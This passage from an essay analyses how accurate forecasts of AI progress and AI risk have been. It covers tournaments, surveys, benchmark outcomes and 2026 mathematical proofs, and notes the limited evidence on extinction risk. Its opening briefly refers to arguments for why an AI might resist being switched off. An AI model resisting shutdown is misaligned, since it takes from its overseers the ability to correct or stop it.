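| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers may have learned something, since someone who has never heard why an AI might resist being switched off has good reason to reconsider after hearing it. But nobody can check the new answers against events, so the survey cannot show whether 57% is closer to the truth than 50%. It measures only persuasion. A persuasive talk on the other side would presumably have moved the same newcomers the other way, and the two changes could not both have made their answers more accurate.

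The direction of the change was also predictable from the title of the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Listeners who know beforehand that a speaker will present the case for danger should allow for the one-sided selection of arguments. If everyone did so perfectly, a talk like this would lower estimates about as often as it raised them, depending on whether the case was stronger or weaker than expected. Instead, 29 people raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. Their confidence also rose, most of all among those who had known only a little.

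Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if those who left early were unconvinced, the true shift was smaller. The audience also answered straight after the talk, when the speaker's reasons were freshest in their minds, and nobody surveyed them again. A better experiment would send half of a willing audience to hear Soares and the other half to hear an equally good speaker who thinks the danger is remote, then survey everyone again three months later. If the two groups gave similar answers by then, the talks would have changed little beyond what people said that evening.

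## How accurate have the forecasts been so far?

Some shorter-range forecasts about AI have now reached their target dates, though nobody can say whether the Harvard audience moved closer to the truth. The checks are few and uneven, and nearly all of them concern what AI systems can do, because test scores are much easier to verify than effects on society.

### The tournament's first 38 questions

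The 38 XPT questions with outcomes by mid-2025 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is the distance between the 50th and 3rd percentiles.

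Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which made it slightly better than predicting no change but no better than extending the trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. For example, a forecast that nobody will use a nuclear weapon by a certain year is almost always right, so it scores well even though it would miss the rare case in which someone does.

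AI progress was not slow. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions. Three are about language models' scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

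| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four outcomes are far from independent because better language models raised all the scores together, so they provide little more evidence than a single outcome would. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would make the results about 65 times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'.

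The experts' advantage did not extend to green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did on both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. This may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

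### Overtaken within weeks

LEAP's forecasts are more recent, and few of its questions have closed. Two early results suggest that its experts also expected too little.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked respondents to forecast the best score any AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for the end of 2030.

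A comment under the institute's post makes the experts' error look smaller. The hard set had only 15 problems, so the 14% they forecast means about two correct answers and the actual 33% means five. When the survey went out, the four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. The experts still guessed too low by three problems, but on such a short test luck could account for one or two of them.

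The other result concerns METR's measure of the longest software task an AI can handle. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When LEAP opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the rise that experts expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks, and their forecast could hold only if the record grew by less than 10% in the rest of the year.

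The record jumps when METR publishes a result, not when a laboratory builds the model, so some of that speed comes from the publication schedule. But this forecast, like the one on programming problems, was low apparently because respondents expected the next few steps to be about as large as the last few, when in fact they were larger.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who already believed that AI would advance quickly did better over a single year. The AI Digest, which publishes an AI newsletter, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, mostly its own readers and followers on X. Epoch AI describes them as junior and worried. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The table shows seven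 of their forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Question | Figure when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
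| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, the one for SWE-Bench was too high, and those for OSWorld and Cybench were too low. This is a much better record than the XPT's on AI, but it covers one year instead of about three, and the most impressive match, on FrontierMath, was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 25%. The median among people who answered before the announcement was roughly 30% too low and the median among those who answered afterwards was roughly 10% too high, so the errors offset each other in the combined median.

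Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the seven questions they gave 906 usable ranges, and about 77% contained the outcome, close to the ideal of 80%. By question, the share ranged from 87% on SWE-Bench to 58% on revenue. Everyone who answers a question is scored against the same outcome, so one surprising year can make hundreds of people look overconfident at once.

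The forecasts were least accurate on revenue. The survey displayed a figure for OpenAI that was several months old, and the low starting point may have lowered the forecasts, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. People who expected AI to change the world still underestimated how much customers would pay for it and overestimated how much the public would worry.

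Three questions about risk have also been resolved. The median forecasts were 60%, 65% and 30% that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for hacking, for AI acting on its own, and for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, respectively. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but these results are not evidence that people who are good at predicting test scores are also good at predicting risks.

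Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted scores on the five benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but a difference that large would arise by chance about four times in ten. Epoch AI's explanation is that people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. For example, one person may see a high score on a programming test as a step towards automating research, while another thinks the test has little in common with maintaining millions of lines of code.

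### A mathematics problem more than twenty years early

ESPAI asked about tasks that were further off, and each task in the 2023 survey drew around 250 estimates. One was to take a list of famous open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". Another was to write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. The combined forecast gave AI an even chance of writing the bestseller within ten years. Grace and colleagues report that the forecast for the mathematics problem was about 20 years later, or roughly 2050.

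That date was inconsistent with the survey's combined date of 2047 for HLMI. HLMI covers every task, including proving theorems, but the survey's chart ranks the unsolved problem after HLMI.

AI solved problems of this kind within about three years. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes AI's solution of one long-standing problem, the Jacobian conjecture, in July 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The maintainers of Lean and its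 mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the next day that the proof is correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of volunteers had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

The Riemann proof does not meet ESPAI's condition about human input. Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Anthropic's model Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The work took months. *Quanta Magazine* contrasted the proof with the several hundred mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

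The Navier–Stokes solution comes closer. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by computer scientists, notes that OpenAI wrote out its results fully in Lean. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, said the company's model completed the solution from one prompt. But he alleged that OpenAI sent the prompt only after hearing about the pair's approach, which two other mathematicians had devised, and a strict judge could call that human input. The problem's formulation is also disputed. The proof settles the version written by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, but it depends on a term that most experts leave out.

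On a lenient reading, ESPAI's combined date was more than twenty years too late, and on a strict reading it still looks very late. If anything, the error is larger, because ESPAI defined a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A solution in September 2026 therefore means that the task was feasible by then at the latest. For the forecast gap of 20 years between the novel and the theorem to be right, a machine would have had to be able to write a bestseller by 2006.

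An event that happens early doesn't prove a forecast wrong, since someone who gives it an even chance of happening by 2050 can also give it some chance of happening by 2026. But the revisions suggest where the forecasts went wrong. Between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT was released, respondents who were asked for dates moved their forecast for an AI-written bestseller about six years earlier. Their dates for AI that routinely proves publishable theorems hardly moved, though that estimate is uncertain by about seven years either way. They had just seen language models write fluent prose, and they seem to have revised their forecasts for writing. In April 2024 an annual report on AI still ranked machines below humans in competition-level mathematics. Three months later, a system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

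LEAP's 2025 question about the Millennium problems was looser, since it also counted solutions that AI substantially helped with. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 20% chance of this by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The Riemann proof fits the wording, because Alpöge wrote that he found it "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). If the experts' probability rose steadily towards 2030, they would have given about a 5% chance of a solution by November 2026. One event that seemed 5% likely is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but it counts for more because the experts' forecasts on programming problems and task length also fell short.

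### Milestones that came late, and people who changed their minds

Some checks find that experts were too cautious, but in one they expected slightly too much progress. Zhang and colleagues added up the probabilities that researchers surveyed in 2016 had given to various milestones being reached by the start of 2022. The total was 3.92, so the researchers expected about four milestones, and two had happened. A sample surveyed in 2019 expected 1.65, and one had happened. Neither difference is statistically significant.

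The forecasts were poor at timing individual milestones. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave an even chance of AI beating top poker players by the middle of 2021, and it happened in July 2019. They said late 2033 for beating human scores on the full set of Atari games, and a system did it in March 2020. Researchers surveyed in 2019, five or six months before that announcement, still said 2024. A group can be roughly right about how many breakthroughs to expect and have little idea which ones are coming. Some milestones may also have been feasible before anyone tried to achieve them, which would make the 2016 forecasts look more optimistic than they were.

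In 2019, Zhang and colleagues also invited all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey to answer again, and 84 replied. Of these, 49 had answered the HLMI question in the same format both times, so a change of format cannot explain any difference in their answers. The year by which this group gave HLMI an even chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2076.

If people learn nothing new, their predicted date should stay the same and the wait should shrink as the years pass. This group's wait grew from 46 years to 57. With so few people, the change could easily be chance, and separate samples show a smaller shift, from 2058 in the first survey to 2060 in the second. LEAP has a larger group of repeat respondents, 264 experts and superforecasters, and their answers did shift in one direction. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely become a "technology of the century" rose from 38% to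 53% in nine months.

The 49 moved their dates for HLMI later, but the researchers newly surveyed in 2019 gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of 18 nearer milestones. These included writing a bestselling novel (25 years earlier) and succeeding in the Putnam, a difficult mathematics contest for students (29 years earlier). The new group's dates for HLMI had no significant correlation with their dates for the milestones, though each milestone had only about 37 forecasts, too few to rule out a modest link. If the two sets of beliefs are separate, an accurate forecast about poker is little reason to trust the same researcher more about HLMI.

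### A hundred forecasts from 1967

Surveys of AI researchers are too recent to show how accurate their forecasts are over three decades, but an older set of technology predictions gives some idea. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright later had eight experts independently grade each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). About 45 of the 100 forecasts received an average grade of 2 or lower, which counted as a pass.

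The graders gave the highest marks to cheap worldwide communication, the business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave the lowest to missile defence, digging with nuclear explosives, and human hibernation, which appeared on the list twice. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. If that was their confidence in each item, they were badly overconfident. A forecaster who assigns a 90% probability to each of 100 events, 45 of which happen, gets a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

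Kahn and Wiener may have meant something weaker, since they also wrote that their book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future. But they followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one, or a probability of 83%, so each of the hundred "very likely" innovations should have had a higher probability than that. Muehlhauser therefore accepts the stronger reading.

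Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list overestimated technological progress, while most recent AI forecasts have underestimated it. Moving every date earlier might improve today's surveys, but the same correction would have made the 1967 list less accurate. Vague wording also made grading harder. The experts agreed most about plain statements, such as broadcasts from satellites to homes, and least about ones like new techniques for keeping fit. Questions in the XPT and LEAP are far more precise, but grading "net impact on human society" in 2040 will still require judgment.

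### Little evidence about extinction

In the checks so far, informed people have come close when forecasting AI capabilities a year ahead on tests with a visible trend. They have done worse over several years, and AI experts have recently expected slower progress than occurred. These results don't easily carry over to forecasts of the chance of extinction.

The XPT found that short-run accuracy was unrelated to beliefs about extinction, but a real link between skill and those beliefs would be hard to detect in its data. Participants' scores were close together and were based on 38 questions, many of them about hydrogen prices or nuclear weapons, so luck probably explains much of their ranking.

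Even if humanity survives to 2100, that will barely help show whose forecasts of AI-caused extinction were more accurate. The XPT's superforecasters put the probability of such an extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and its AI experts put it at 3%, so they gave its absence probabilities of 99.62% and 97%. An observer who initially considered the two groups equally likely to be right should, after 78 years without extinction, raise their trust in the superforecasters from 50% to 50.7%. The rule that nothing changes has also been right about human extinction so far, but no one would be left to record the case in which it failed.

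Some people's estimates of the risk depend on their forecasts of capabilities. A superforecaster who put the risk of extinction at 0.38% because powerful AI seemed a century away has reason to reconsider after giving less than a 10% chance to results that arrived within three years. Someone who already expected powerful AI soon, but thought people would keep control of it, has almost no reason to change their estimate because an AI won an Olympiad medal. The published medians do not separate these two kinds of sceptic.

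More XPT questions will close in 2030, including one about AI in general rather than a single test. It asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written at length about the dangers of advanced AI, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' view of the pace of AI by nine to one, while if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only 99 to 91.
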